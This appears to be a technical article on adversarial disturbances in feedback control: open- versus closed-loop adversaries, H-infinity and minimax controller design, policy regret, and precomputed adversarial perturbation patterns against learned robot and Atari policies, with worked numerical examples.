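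The lower figure still holds if the adversary builds the ring as the agent moves, as long as the adversary commits, when a link comes into view, to whether that link will be longer than all the others combined. If it will be, the adversary must also fix the rest of the ring at that point. This adversary can therefore react to most of the agent's random choices without gaining anything.

### Wrong models and controllers that learn

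An adversary that plans with the wrong model of the controller mispredicts how the state will respond. For example, an adversary might believe the controller uses u = −0.3x when it really uses the overcorrecting u = −2.1x. The adversary plans a constant push of 1, expecting to drive the state toward 10, but the state settles at about 0.53, as in the earlier example.

Watching the state doesn't automatically fix this. Suppose the state starts at x = 0.5 and the adversary reacts by pushing away from the centre, the rule that suits the policy it assumes. The state stays positive, so the push is always +1 and the result is again 0.53. To do better, the adversary has to notice that the plant isn't behaving as predicted and change its rule.

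How quickly a precomputed perturbation sequence stops matching the plant's actual state depends on the plant's dynamics. If the plant multiplies an error of 0.01 in the starting state by 0.9 at each step, the error shrinks to less than 0.001 in 30 steps. If it multiplies the error by 1.2 instead, the error grows to about 2.4 over the same 30 steps. A walking robot that has begun to tip is more like the second plant.

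In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) show that an adversary that reacts to the live state can still work when moved from a simulator to a real machine. They trained it in simulation against a walking controller for ANYmal, a four-legged robot. The adversary read the same observations as the controller. It could falsify the robot's estimate of its own tilt and heading by up to 3 degrees and its velocity commands by up to 0.5 m/s (0.5 rad/s for turning).

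This destabilised both the real and the simulated robot, and the attack failed on both when the researchers reduced the orientation error to 2 degrees. The close match suggests the simulator was accurate in the respects that mattered. The test didn't compare the reacting adversary with a replayed sequence, so it doesn't show how much the live readings contributed.

The equivalence between open-loop and closed-loop adversaries also holds for a controller that keeps learning during the run, if the adversary knows the learning rule and nothing random enters. What the controller learns is another kind of memory, so the adversary can simulate it too. The equivalence fails if the controller explores at random or receives data from outside the run, such as updates from other robots in a fleet.

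When an adversary can't predict how the controller will learn, seeing the live state gives it a new way to interfere. *An Online Learning Analysis of Minimax Adaptive Control* (Renganathan, Iannelli and Rantzer, 2023) considers a controller with a finite list of candidate models of its plant. At each step, the controller acts on the model that has best fitted the past data. The paper constructs a disturbance equal to a false model's prediction minus the true model's prediction, which makes the plant move exactly as the false model predicts.

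In a scalar version, the true plant multiplies the state by 1.2 and the false model multiplies it by 0.8. The adversary applies w = −0.4x(t), which stays within a limit of 1 as long as x is within 2.5 of the centre. This perturbation depends on the current state, so an adversary that can neither see nor predict the state can't produce it.

A disturbance can deceive the controller without harming it. In the scalar version, the misleading push moves the plant toward the centre. Renganathan and colleagues likewise note that their disturbance need not be the most damaging one. They also prove that the controller's shortfall, compared with a robust controller that knows the true plant, grows more slowly than the length of the run.

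### When the controller is the uncertain one

In most of these examples the adversary lacked some information. If the controller is the one that lacks it, a closed-loop adversary may have no advantage at all. Ho (2026), in *Consistent Model Chasing Is Minimax Optimal*, analyses the plant

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + u(t) + w(t)

which starts at 0, with |w(t)| ≤ 1. The coefficient a is constant and lies somewhere between −Δ and Δ. The adversary chooses a and the pushes. The controller knows Δ and sees every state exactly, but doesn't know a. The score is the peak, meaning the greatest distance from 0 that the state reaches during the run. Ho proves that the lowest peak any controller can guarantee is exactly 1 + Δ.

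With Δ = 2 the guaranteed peak is 3, and the adversary can force it in two steps. The state starts at 0, where the controller's best move is u = 0. The adversary applies a perturbation of 1, which moves the state to 1. The controller has learned nothing about a, because a was multiplied by zero.

In the second step, a·x could be anything from −2 to 2, so the controller does best to assume the midpoint and play u = 0 again. With a = 2 and another push of 1, the state becomes 2 + 0 + 1 = 3. If the controller had guessed a = 1 and played u = −1, the adversary could have reached −4 with a = −2 and a push of −1.

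The jump to 3 also reveals the value of a. The push can't have exceeded 1, so a must be at least 2, which is also the largest value allowed. From then on the controller cancels a·x exactly, and the state stays within 1 of the centre. Ho's optimal controller works this way throughout, tracking which values of a fit the data and acting on their midpoint. Under this controller, no adversary can push the state's peak above 1 + Δ, whether or not it reacts to the state.

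The adversary in this attack can choose a without seeing the controller's second action. If the controller is deterministic, the adversary can predict that action and fix everything beforehand. If the controller is randomised, it can't, but Ho shows that knowing the average action is enough. The adversary gives its first push the same sign as the controller's average first action. It then picks the extreme value of a whose effect reinforces the average second action, and pushes in the direction the state will move on average. The average state after two steps is then at least 1 + Δ from zero. The average distance from zero can't be less than that, so a sequence fixed beforehand forces an average peak of at least 1 + Δ, and the adversary gains nothing by watching the run when the controller plays its best.

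Randomising helped in the coin game because the controller could play only +1 or −1. If it could also have played 0, the average of the two, the cost would have been at most 1, instead of the 2 it got with the coin. In Ho's problem the controller can play any number, so randomising does not help it.

The adversary's strength here depends far more on what it may alter than on what it may see. If it could choose a new value of a at every step, again with Δ = 2, it could drive the state to at least 1, then 3, then 7, then 15, and no controller could stop it. The order in which the adversary and controller commit to their choices can also matter, a question with a formal treatment in robust control.

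### What a learner should regret

A similar problem arises in online learning theory and affects how to judge a controller that improves as it runs. The usual measure is regret, the learner's total loss minus the loss of the best fixed choice in hindsight. This makes sense against an oblivious adversary, which would have done the same things whatever the learner chose. Arora and colleagues point out that against an adaptive adversary, regret compares the learner with a situation that could never happen, in which the learner plays the fixed choice but the adversary still reacts to the learner's original actions. They propose policy regret, which compares the learner's loss with what it would have lost if it had played the fixed choice from the start and the adversary had reacted to that.

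In the scalar plant, replayed pushes can have a very different effect from live ones. Suppose the adversary always pushes in the direction the plant is about to move. Against u = −0.3x, starting from 0.5, every push is +1 and the state climbs toward 10. If the same pushes are replayed against u = −2.1x, the state settles at 0.53, so this policy looks much better by the ordinary measure of regret. But a live adversary would have alternated its pushes to match the state's swings, which would also have approached 10 in size, so switching policies would have gained nothing.

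No learner can guarantee low policy regret against every adaptive adversary. In Arora and colleagues' proof, the adversary picks one action, and a learner that plays it in the first round loses 1 in every later round. A learner that starts with any other action loses nothing. Over 1,000 rounds, a learner that starts with the chosen action half the time loses about 500 on average. Always playing a different action would have avoided that loss, so the learner's policy regret is also about 500. Its ordinary regret is zero because no later choice could have changed the loss.

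Learning becomes possible if the adversary's memory goes back only m rounds. Arora and colleagues have the learner repeat each action for a block of more than m rounds. After the first m rounds of a block, the adversary reacts only to the current action, so the average loss over the block is a fair estimate of that action's loss. For a learner choosing among a fixed set of actions, policy regret then grows as T^(2/3) over T rounds, so the average regret per round shrinks toward zero.

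*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) extends the idea to learners that see only part of the state and face an opponent that adjusts to their recent policies, as human drivers might adjust to a self-driving car. The learner's policy regret grows roughly as the square root of the number of episodes. This result assumes that the opponent's behaviour changes smoothly with the learner's policy, so it does not cover an opponent that responds abruptly to a tiny change.

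Much of the theory of online control compares policies in a way that suits an open-loop adversary. *The Nonstochastic Control Problem* (2019) gives an algorithm for an unknown linear plant under adversarial disturbances, with regret that grows as T^(2/3) against the best linear policy. *Online Control via Counterfactual Tracking* (2026) explains that each rival policy in such a comparison starts from the same state and faces the disturbances that actually occurred. The rival's actions therefore change its states but not the disturbances.

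Such a bound may still hold mathematically when the adversary reacts. *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation* (2026) proves that if an algorithm adds fresh, independent noise to its choices at each step, a low-regret guarantee against an oblivious adversary carries over, with high probability, to an adaptive one. But the guarantee is for ordinary regret, so an operator can't use it to tell whether a different policy would have provoked a gentler response.

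### Reading a measured gap

Suppose a closed-loop adversary does more damage than an open-loop one in a nearly deterministic simulator with a known starting state. The equivalence implies that some fixed sequence would have done about as much damage, so the gap mostly reflects a failure to find that sequence. The search can be very hard because a run of 1,000 steps with 12 forces per step leaves 12,000 numbers to choose, and changing an early one alters the effect of all the later ones. A trained closed-loop adversary can reuse what it has learned whenever a similar state comes up.

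Atari games provide evidence about controllers rather than adversaries. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) tested the Brute, an algorithm that memorises the best sequence of moves it has found, in fully deterministic games. The Brute averaged 6,909 points in Asterix, against 3,501 for DQN, which reacts to the screen. In Freeway, it averaged 1.1 points, against 32.2 for DQN. Because the game was deterministic, replaying a recording of DQN's moves would have scored as well as DQN did, so the Brute did worse in Freeway only because its search didn't find as good a sequence.

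The researchers then made the game repeat the previous move 25% of the time instead of carrying out the new one. The Brute's score in Asterix fell to 308, while DQN still averaged 3,123. Methods like the Brute still do well when only the starting position is randomised, because everything after the start remains predictable.

In a noisy simulator or on a real robot, a gap between the two adversaries reflects both how hard each one is to optimise and how much seeing the live state helps. A researcher can begin to separate these effects by recording the closed-loop adversary's perturbations and replaying them. The replay should reproduce the damage exactly with the same random seed, but will usually do less damage with new seeds. That drop indicates how much the adversary depended on reacting to the live state. It probably overstates the benefit of seeing the state, because the recording was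 fitted to a single run and a sequence optimised over many seeds would do better.

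## How does robust control define the worst-case disturbance?

Robust control, the branch of control engineering that designs for unknown but limited disturbances, defines the worst case as the disturbance that degrades the controller's performance most relative to the disturbance's size. To apply this definition, an engineer must specify how to measure the disturbance's size and the loss of performance, and what the controller may observe. The comparison so far has taken the controller as given, but in robust control the designer also chooses the controller, to make its worst case as mild as possible.

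### From random noise to worst-case signals

Modern control theory at first assumed either random disturbances or none. Kalman formulated its standard design, the linear quadratic regulator (LQR), in 1960. LQR assumes a linear plant and minimises a weighted sum of squared states and squared actions. If the disturbances are independent and random with an average of zero, LQR also minimises the average of this sum, but we can conclude little from this about its performance under other kinds of disturbance.

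A worst-case disturbance can move the state much further than a random one of the same size. In the plant x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + w(t), suppose a coin toss sets each disturbance w(t) to +1 or −1. The disturbances mostly cancel, and the typical (root-mean-square) deviation of x from zero settles at about 2.3. If every disturbance is +1, the deviation approaches 10.

*Disturbance Attenuation Regulator I-A* (Mannini and Rawlings, 2026) traces the worst-case approach to Bulgakov, who asked in the 1940s how far bounded inputs could drive a system by a given time. Bulgakov's problem involves no controller design, so solving it means finding the best open-loop attack. Gadzhiev and Stikhin turned it into a game between controller and disturbance in the early 1960s, and Dorato and Drenick introduced the idea to Western engineers in 1964. Progress then stalled; Witsenhausen had pointed out in 1968 that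 ordinary gradient methods can fail to find the solution to such a game.

Zames revived the subject around 1980 by posing a worst-case problem in terms of frequencies. Glover and Doyle translated it back into states and time steps in 1988, and Başar derived it as a dynamic game in 1989.

### The energy gain

The energy of a signal is the sum of its squared values. The gain of a control loop is the square root of the largest possible ratio of output energy to disturbance energy when the plant starts at zero. H-infinity control seeks the controller that minimizes this gain. The name refers to a space of functions named after the mathematician Hardy. Kwakernaak (1993) calls the name somewhat unfortunate in *Robust Control and H∞-Optimization*.

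Kwakernaak explains that for a linear loop the gain equals the peak of its frequency response, and the worst disturbance is a steady oscillation at the peak frequency. That is why a constant push, which has zero frequency, did the most harm under u = −0.3x, and an alternating push did the most under u = −2.1x. The gain from push to state is 10 in both cases, though a finite push only approaches that gain as the run gets longer.

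A bound on the gain covers every disturbance signal, whether it depends on time or on the state, so it is also useful against errors in the engineer's model. Suppose the controlled plant multiplies the state by 0.9 + δ instead of the modeled 0.9. The error acts like a closed-loop disturbance w = δx, even though no adversary chose it. By the small gain theorem, the loop stays stable if the gain times the magnitude of the error is below 1. A gain of 10 therefore allows any δ with magnitude below 0.1. At δ = 0.1, the state would no longer return to zero.

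### Putting a price on the disturbance

Searching directly for the controller with the smallest gain is awkward, because the gain is a ratio. *hinf optimal control dynamic games* (2018) follows the textbook by Başar and Bernhard, who first solve an easier game. The adversary may push as hard as it likes but pays γ² for each unit of energy. This is the soft-constrained game, and its score over N steps is

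L = Σ [x(t)′Qx(t) + u(t)′Ru(t) − γ²w(t)′w(t)] + x(N)′Q_f x(N)

The controller minimises L and the adversary maximises it. The matrices Q, R and Q_f weight the states, the actions and the final state, and a prime means the transpose. If the plant starts at zero and the controller keeps L at or below zero for every disturbance, then the state and control energy is at most γ² times the disturbance energy, and the controller has achieved the level γ.

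For the plant x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t) + w(t), the solution works backwards from the final step. The value of the remaining game from state x at time t is x′M(t)x, where M(N) = Q_f and

M(t) = Q + A′M(t+1)Λ(t)⁻¹A

Λ(t) = I + (BR⁻¹B′ − γ⁻²I)M(t+1)

This is a Riccati recursion, like the one that produces LQR. As γ grows, the penalty on the adversary's disturbance increases, the γ⁻² term goes to zero, and the solution approaches LQR.

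The game has a finite value only if γ is large enough. With a single state, γ² must exceed M(t) at every step from 1 to N. A large push w at step t subtracts γ²w² from the score and adds about M(t+1)w² from the next state onward. If the second amount is larger, the adversary can raise the score without limit by pushing harder. With several states, γ²I − M(t) must be positive definite at every step from 1 to N.

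When the condition holds, both players' best strategies are proportional to the state:

u(t) = −R⁻¹B′M(t+1)Λ(t)⁻¹Ax(t)

w(t) = γ⁻²M(t+1)Λ(t)⁻¹Ax(t)

These strategies form a saddle point, meaning that neither player can do better by changing strategy alone.

### The same disturbance as a rule and as a signal

The worst disturbance above is a closed-loop rule, but an open-loop adversary can also carry it out. In a two-step example, the system is x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) + w(t), all weights equal 1, γ² = 2 and the starting state is 1. The recursion gives M(2) = 1, M(1) = 5/3 and M(0) = 21/11, so the condition holds and the value of the game is about 1.91.

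The controller plays u(0) = −(10/11)x(0) and u(1) = −(2/3)x(1). The adversary plays w(0) = (5/11)x(0) and w(1) = (1/3)x(1). The state goes from 1 to 0.55 to 0.36, and the adversary's two pushes are 0.45 and 0.18. By the replay argument, an adversary that had fixed those two pushes in advance would have produced the same run against this saddle-point controller.

The rule and the written signal produce different disturbances if the controller deviates from its normal behavior. Suppose a fault makes the first action −2 instead of −0.91, and the controller works normally afterwards. The state after one step is −0.55 instead of 0.55. The rule then gives a push of −0.18, away from zero, and the state ends at −0.36. The written signal still gives +0.18, which combines with the controller's correction to bring the state to exactly zero.

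*Feedback Saddle Point Equilibria for Soft-Constrained Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Descriptor* describes the general property that feedback strategies remain an equilibrium if the game restarts from a state off the expected path, while open-loop strategies generally do not. The controller still can't improve its score by deliberately leaving that path. The faulty run scores 4.95 against the prewritten signal, far worse for the controller than 1.91, because the oversized action is itself heavily penalized. It scores 5.08 against the feedback rule.

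### What the controller's information is worth

The smallest achievable γ depends heavily on what the controller can observe. The same two-step plant shows this, now starting from zero.

First suppose the controller must fix both inputs beforehand. If it fixes them at zero, the states after the two steps are w(0) and w(0) + w(1), and their energy is

w(0)² + [w(0) + w(1)]² = 2w(0)² + 2w(0)w(1) + w(1)²

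The largest ratio of 2w(0)² + 2w(0)w(1) + w(1)² to w(0)² + w(1)² is the larger eigenvalue of the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), which is (3 + √5)/2, or about 2.618. The adversary reaches it by making the first push about 1.618 times the second. Other fixed inputs can't lower this maximum, because they add no term that grows with the square of the pushes, so their effect on the ratio becomes negligible when the pushes are large enough. An open-loop controller can therefore guarantee only levels above √2.618, or about 1.62.

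Now let the controller read x(1) before choosing u(1). With M(2) = 1, the recursion gives

M(1) = 1 + γ²/(2γ² − 1)

The condition γ² > M(1) becomes 2γ⁴ − 4γ² + 1 > 0. The relevant solution is γ² > 1 + 1/√2 ≈ 1.707, so a controller with feedback can guarantee any level γ above about 1.31.

A direct check confirms the figure. At the threshold, the controller applies u(1) = −0.71x(1), and the worst pushes are 1 followed by 0.41. The state goes to 1 and then to 0.71, so the total energy of the states and actions is 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2. The energy of the pushes is 1.17, so the ratio is 2/1.17, or about 1.71.

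By the replay argument, the feedback controller's worst case is 1.31 against either kind of adversary. Letting the controller see the state lowered the threshold from 1.62. At γ² = 2, the value used in the previous example, a controller that had to fix its inputs in advance would have no finite worst case.

The gap between controllers with and without feedback widens as the run gets longer. On this plant, the best level for a controller with fixed inputs is about 6.7 over ten steps and 64 over a hundred, because the effects of the disturbances accumulate uncorrected. With feedback, the level never exceeds √2, about 1.41, for a run of any length. A controller that receives its readings late does at least as well as one with no readings, but no better than one that receives them promptly.

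### Who moves first

In the feedback game, the controller reads the state but must act before it knows the current disturbance. *Disturbance Attenuation for Linear Systems* (Mannini, Hespanha and Rawlings, 2025) explains why this order matters. In a min-max problem, the controller commits first and the disturbance responds, while a max-min problem reverses the order. When one side's loss is the other's gain, each side does at least as well moving second as it would moving first.

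They compare the two orders for a system in steady state, where the state is x = Y_u u + Y_w w, the cost is half of x′Qx + u′Ru, and the disturbance satisfies |w|² ≤ α. The optimal costs are

min-max: (α/2)·|Y_w′QY_w|

max-min: (α/2)·|Y_w′QY_w − Y_w′QY_u(Y_u′QY_u + R)⁻¹Y_u′QY_w|

The bars denote the largest eigenvalue, and the subtracted term is the reduction in cost from seeing the disturbance before acting. With one state and every coefficient equal to 1, a controller that moves first does best to play u = 0, because any other action helps the adversary in one direction. Its cost is α/2. A controller that sees w first plays u = −w/2, which leaves half of the disturbance in the state and half in the action, for a cost of α/4.

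The same advantage appears in the two-step game that starts from zero, where a controller that could see each push before responding could guarantee any level above about 0.85, compared with 1.31 for one that sees only the state. A drone with a sensor that measures gusts before they arrive is closer to the first case, while one that detects a gust only from its own drift is in the second. For levels above 1.31, the soft-constrained game has a saddle point, so its value is the same in either order of play.

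### Hard limits make the best controller nonlinear

Real disturbances have limits rather than prices, and a hard limit changes the best controller. Consider a single step in which the adversary must keep |w| ≤ 1 and the cost is

u² + (x + u + w)²

The worst push always goes in the direction of x + u, so the controller's worst-case cost is u² + (|x + u| + 1)². If x is between −1 and 1, the best action is u = −x, which cancels the state completely. If x is greater than 1, the best action is u = −(x + 1)/2, and if x is less than −1, it is u = (1 − x)/2.

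| Starting state x | Best action u | Cost if the controller commits first | Cost if the adversary reveals w first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.25 | 1.125 |
| 1 | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | −2 | 8 | 8 |

The best policy is nonlinear, even though the plant is linear and the cost is quadratic. Near zero, it is the H-infinity controller, u = −x. Far from zero, the disturbance is small compared with the state, so the policy has the same slope as the LQR controller, u = −x/2.

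Mannini and colleagues prove the general version for a linear plant, a quadratic cost and a total energy budget α. The linear H-infinity controller is optimal in a region around the origin. Outside it, the optimal controller is nonlinear and approaches LQR as the starting state grows. Whether a state falls inside the region depends on its size relative to √α. In one of their scalar examples, the region runs from −√3 to √3, while in another it contains only zero.

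The nonlinear controller then re-solved the problem at every step of a 12,000-step simulation. In the first example, its cost was about 8% lower than a standard H-infinity controller's while the state was far from zero, but this advantage faded once the state entered the linear region and stayed there. In the second example, disturbances kept pushing the state back out of that region, and the 8% reduction lasted. Both examples used scalar plants and disturbances partly chosen to be the worst case.

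In the table, the two costs are equal from x = 1 outward, where there is a saddle point in ordinary strategies. Closer to zero the costs differ, and the adversary does worse if it has to reveal a definite push. A saddle point exists there only if the players may use mixed strategies, which means choosing at random with fixed probabilities. Didinsky and Başar found these two regions in *Design of minimax controllers for linear systems with nonzero initial conditions* (1990; journal version 1992).

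In the one-step example, only the adversary needs to randomise. At x = 0, it can choose +1 or −1 with equal probability. The controller then can't do better than u = 0, and the average cost is 1, the same as if the adversary had moved second. At x = 0.5, the adversary should choose +1 with probability 3/4 and −1 otherwise. It can draw the disturbance before the run as long as the controller doesn't have access to the result, so an open-loop adversary that randomises secretly can achieve the full min-max cost in this example.

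### One energy budget or a limit at every step

A limit on a disturbance's total energy and a limit on its peak lead to different worst cases. On the plant x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + w(t), an adversary limited to |w(t)| ≤ 1 pushes with 1 at every step and drives the state toward 10. If the squares of its pushes must instead sum to at most 4, the adversary maximizes the final state by pushing harder over time, because the effects of early pushes decay. It starts with a small push, makes each one about 1.11 times the last, and ends with a push of 0.87. The state reaches about 4.6.

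Mannini and Rawlings show that when one budget covers the whole run, the best controller depends on both the current state and the remaining budget. Once the budget is used up, the controller is plain LQR. Tracking both quantities would normally make the calculation impractical, so they replace the budget with a single multiplier λ, which plays the role of γ². The controller solves for λ again at each step, which took about ten seconds for random systems with 300 states.

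A companion paper, *Disturbance Attenuation Regulator II* (Mannini and Rawlings, 2026), argues that separate limits at each step describe physical disturbances better than a limit on total energy, because wind and sensor noise don't adjust to stay within a total. The objection is fair, although a signal written beforehand can also use up a fixed total of energy without any memory of earlier steps. The worst signal is implausible as weather because someone would have had to plan it.

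Whether an attacker's disturbance should be limited at each step or in total depends on the physical constraint being modeled. A thruster with a fixed maximum force has a limit at every step, while one that runs on a small battery has something closer to a total budget across all steps.

Mannini and Rawlings also compared the solutions numerically on a scalar plant. In one case the adversary could apply a disturbance of size up to 1 at every step, and in the other it could distribute the same total energy freely across the steps. When only the total energy was limited, a larger starting state moved the solution toward LQR. With a limit at every step, the solution stayed close to H-infinity for most of a long run, whatever the starting state. A plausible reason is that the adversary can still push just as hard after the controller has reduced the initial deviation, so the disturbance matters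 again. They observed this pattern in every case they tested but have not proved when it must occur.

### Is worst-case design too cautious?

The usual complaint about H-infinity control is that it prepares for disturbances that will never happen. Kwakernaak makes a similar point about model errors. If one parameter of the plant varies a lot, the engineer needs a large bound to cover it. That bound also admits many other errors, including some that change the structure of the plant, so a design may fail the robustness test even though the real variation is harmless.

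The scalar loop shows how conservative the small gain test can be. With the policy u = −0.3x, a constant error δ leaves the loop stable whenever 0.9 + δ lies between −1 and 1, so δ can be anywhere between −1.9 and 0.1. The small gain theorem certifies only errors smaller than 0.1 in magnitude, because it also has to cover errors that change over time or react to the state. An error that flips sign in step with the plant could do harm where a constant error would not.

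Designing for the worst case also appears to reduce performance under ordinary disturbances. Rawlings and Mannini (2025), in *Optimal feedback solutions to the disturbance attenuation regulator*, simulated a car suspension and a chemical reactor under disturbances such as bumps, ramps and steps. LQR performed better than their worst-case controller in 70.1% of the suspension cases and 69.9% of the reactor cases. None of these disturbances was designed to defeat the controller, which favours LQR. The percentages also don't measure how much better the winning controller was in each case, and a worst-case controller is meant to help in rare bad runs.

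Engineers can make a robust controller less cautious in several ways. Kwakernaak recommends weighting the design toward the frequencies where disturbances occur and describing slow and fast model errors separately. A designer can also choose γ above the minimum. In a one-step game with unit weights, the controller cancels a fraction 1/(2 − 1/γ²) of the state. This fraction is close to 1 when γ is just above 1, equals 2/3 when γ² = 2, and approaches 1/2, the LQR value, as γ grows. Mannini and colleagues' nonlinear controller automatically becomes less cautious when the disturbance is small compared with the state.

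How cautious to be depends on the source of the disturbance. If it is wind, average performance probably matters most, and a designer who uses the worst case gives up some of it for protection against unlikely gusts. If it is a person trying to make the controller fail, the worst case is a reasonable forecast of what a capable attacker would do, unlike an average over random gusts.

### What carries over to a neural policy

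The definitions also apply to nonlinear systems. An engineer can fix a trained policy, penalize an adversary by γ² per unit of disturbance energy, and check whether any disturbance gives the adversary a positive net score. The replay argument still applies under the same conditions, and a policy with better observations can still provide a guarantee at least as strong as one with worse observations.

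The Riccati recursion requires the value of the remaining game to be a quadratic function of the state at every step. A linear plant with a quadratic objective and a quadratic penalty on the disturbance guarantees this. A neural network in the loop generally makes the value non-quadratic, so the formulas for M(t) and the worst-case disturbance no longer apply.

Even one nonlinearity can make the gain misleading. Suppose the policy is still u = −0.3x on the plant x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t) + w(t), but the motor limits u to between −1 and 1. A constant push of 0.3 moves the state to 3, as the gain of 10 predicts. A constant push of 0.5 should move it to 5, but the motor hits its limit when the state reaches 3.33, and the correction is then too small to stop the state from growing without bound. Tests with small pushes are enough to predict the effect of large ones in a linear loop, where doubling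 the push doubles the response, but not necessarily with a neural policy.

Witsenhausen's warning applies to neural policies too. In the one-step game from x = 0, the best action is u = 0, but the gradient there isn't zero for either of the adversary's best pushes. A designer who repeatedly finds the best response to the latest attack would alternate between two actions. The best response to a push of +1 is u = −0.5, but the adversary then switches to −1, for which the best response is u = +0.5. Rawlings and Mannini note that machine-learning researchers rediscovered the underlying problem in 2020. Anyone who trains a policy and an adversary against each other by gradient steps may encounter it.

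Linear analysis can still help close to an operating point, where a smooth policy and plant behave almost linearly. Pan and Başar characterise the departures from a nominal model that a minimax controller will tolerate in *Robustness of Minimax Controllers to Nonlinear Perturbations*, and give one linear and one nonlinear example. The worst disturbance of a linearised loop can also serve as a baseline in tests of learned controllers. For the full nonlinear game, the recursion becomes an equation over the whole state space. Reachability methods try to solve this equation, which gets much harder as the number of state variables rises.

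## How are perturbations fixed in advance against a learned policy?

An open-loop adversary has to search for a damaging disturbance before the run, because no simple formula gives the worst one when a neural network is in the loop. It can look for a single pattern to add to every observation, or for a sequence with a different value at each step. Finding a single pattern requires only the policy and some recorded observations, while finding a sequence also requires a model of the plant's response.

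### One pattern for every observation

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues introduced single patterns of this kind, called universal perturbations, for image classifiers. To build one against a policy, the adversary collects observations s from ordinary runs, together with the correct action a for each, and solves

maximise over δ: the average of L(π(s + δ), a), with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here δ is the pattern, ε is the most it may change any pixel, and L measures how far the policy's action is from the correct one.

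Kalra, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?*, solve this by starting with a blank pattern and adding it to every recorded image. They use the policy's gradient to find how the total error would change with each pixel of the pattern, then move each pixel a small fixed amount in the direction that raises the error. They reset any pixel that has passed ±ε to that limit, and repeat. *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (2026) describes the general method, projected gradient descent, as a cycle of gradient steps and projections back onto the allowed set.

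All the expensive work happens before the run, so applying the pattern costs almost nothing.

The attacks of Huang et al. (2017) computed a new gradient for every input. *CopyCAT* (Hussenot, Geist and Pietquin, 2019) instead used stored masks, one for each action in an Atari game. The researchers optimised each mask over 10,000 recorded observations to make the policy choose that action when the mask was added to any frame. A second policy watched the live game and decided which action the victim should take next, so the attack as a whole was closed-loop even though the masks were fixed in advance. *Manipulating Neural Policies with Adversarial Observations*, by the same researchers, showed that an attack meant only to disrupt the policy still works when reduced to one constant pattern, which is fully open-loop.

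In the *CopyCAT* experiments, the masks steered a DQN policy to play like Rainbow, a stronger algorithm. With a large enough perturbation budget, more than 99% of the victim's actions matched the intended ones and its score rose to Rainbow's. At a weaker setting, 85% matched, but the score never reached Rainbow's. A one-step gradient attack computed afresh for each frame achieved a match rate of at most about 75% in Space Invaders. Both methods aimed for the same target actions, chosen during play, so the stored masks probably did better because Hussenot and colleagues had used far more computation to make them.

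In *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Tekgul and Marchal (2021) tested fully precomputed patterns on three Atari games and three training algorithms. They recorded one episode, kept the frames in which the choice of action mattered most, and searched for a pattern that changed the action in 95% of them. One version used a separate pattern for each of the four frames in the policy's input, and another used the same pattern for all four. On a brightness scale of 0 to 1, a budget of 0.01 was enough for either version to destroy the policy's performance in all but one case, while random noise of the same size had little effect.

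Against a DQN policy playing Pong, the two versions took about 36 and 138 seconds to compute. Applying them took 0.027 milliseconds per input, well within the roughly 16 milliseconds between frames. A one-step gradient attack took 1.3 milliseconds, which also fits, but it has to change all four frames in the policy's input, and three of those are already in the policy's memory by the time the adversary can calculate the perturbation.

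Tekgul and Marchal also attacked two simulated walking robots, whose policies read numbers such as joint positions instead of images. These attacks needed a budget of about 0.2. They searched for patterns that lowered the policy's estimate of future reward, but a lower estimate doesn't always come with a worse action, so they suggest targeting the action directly.

### Patterns against policies trained by imitation

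Kalra and colleagues compared five kinds of policy trained by behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning. Vanilla BC predicts an action directly from the observation. LSTM-GMM adds a memory and predicts a spread of possible actions. IBC scores many candidate actions and takes the best. Diffusion Policy starts from random noise and refines it into a short series of actions. VQ-BET builds actions from a learned set of movements.

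The simulated robot arm had to lift a cube (Lift), move a drink can to a small bin (Can) or fit a square nut over a rod (Square). Kalra and colleagues added a fixed pattern to each of the two camera views, changing each pixel by up to a sixteenth of the brightness range. They computed the patterns with full access to each policy and tested them from 150 starting positions per task. The table gives success rates first without the patterns, then with them.

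| Policy | Lift | Can | Square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla BC | 97% → 7% | 76% → 0% | 50% → 0% |
| LSTM-GMM | 95% → 0% | 90% → 5% | 51% → 0% |
| IBC | 76% → 69% | 2% → 1% | 0% → 1% |
| Diffusion Policy | 100% → 47% | 97% → 0% | 96% → 1% |
| VQ-BET | 100% → 41% | 97% → 1% | 59% → 2% |

IBC looks robust on Lift, but it could barely do the other two tasks even without an attack, so its robustness can't be judged from them. Diffusion Policy and VQ-BET also held up better than the two older methods on Lift, though their results varied by about 35 percentage points between random seeds. Kalra and colleagues suspect that randomness in how IBC selects actions protects it. Diffusion Policy is random too, but they think the fixed pattern shifts every stage of its refinement in the same direction.

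Patterns computed on one policy sometimes worked on another. A pattern made for Diffusion Policy cut Vanilla BC's success on Can to 1%, compared with 72% under random noise of the same size, but left it at 93% on Lift. A pattern made for one Diffusion Policy left a separately trained one at 0% on Can and 12% on Square, but at 97% on Lift. The adversary therefore seems to need the exact weights on Lift, the easy task. Random noise alone reduced LSTM-GMM's success on Lift to 41%, so part of its collapse there has little to do with how the pattern was computed.

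### Planning a sequence through the loop

The search for a universal pattern never simulates the plant, so it can't exploit timing. Timing greatly increased the damage under the overcorrecting policy u = −2.1x. To find a well-timed sequence, the adversary can treat the whole run as one calculation and differentiate the total cost with respect to every push. Engineers already differentiate through closed-loop runs to train controllers. *Topological Feasibility Guarantees for Differentiable Predictive Control* (2026) describes applying the chain rule repeatedly through a simulated closed loop to get the gradient with respect to the policy's parameters. *MetaTune* (2026) carries the effects on cost backward through the loop to tune a robot's controller. An adversary keeps the policy fixed and adjusts the disturbance to raise the cost.

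Each round has a forward pass and a backward pass. In the forward pass, the adversary simulates the run with its current sequence and stores the states. In the backward pass, it computes p(t), the amount by which the total cost would change per unit change in x(t). If c(x) is the cost of being in state x, then

p(T) = c′(x(T))

p(t) = c′(x(t)) + A(t)·p(t+1)

where A(t) is the effect of the present state on the next one, including the policy's response. In the scalar plant with u = −0.3x, A is 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9. A push w(t) adds directly to x(t+1), so its gradient is p(t+1).

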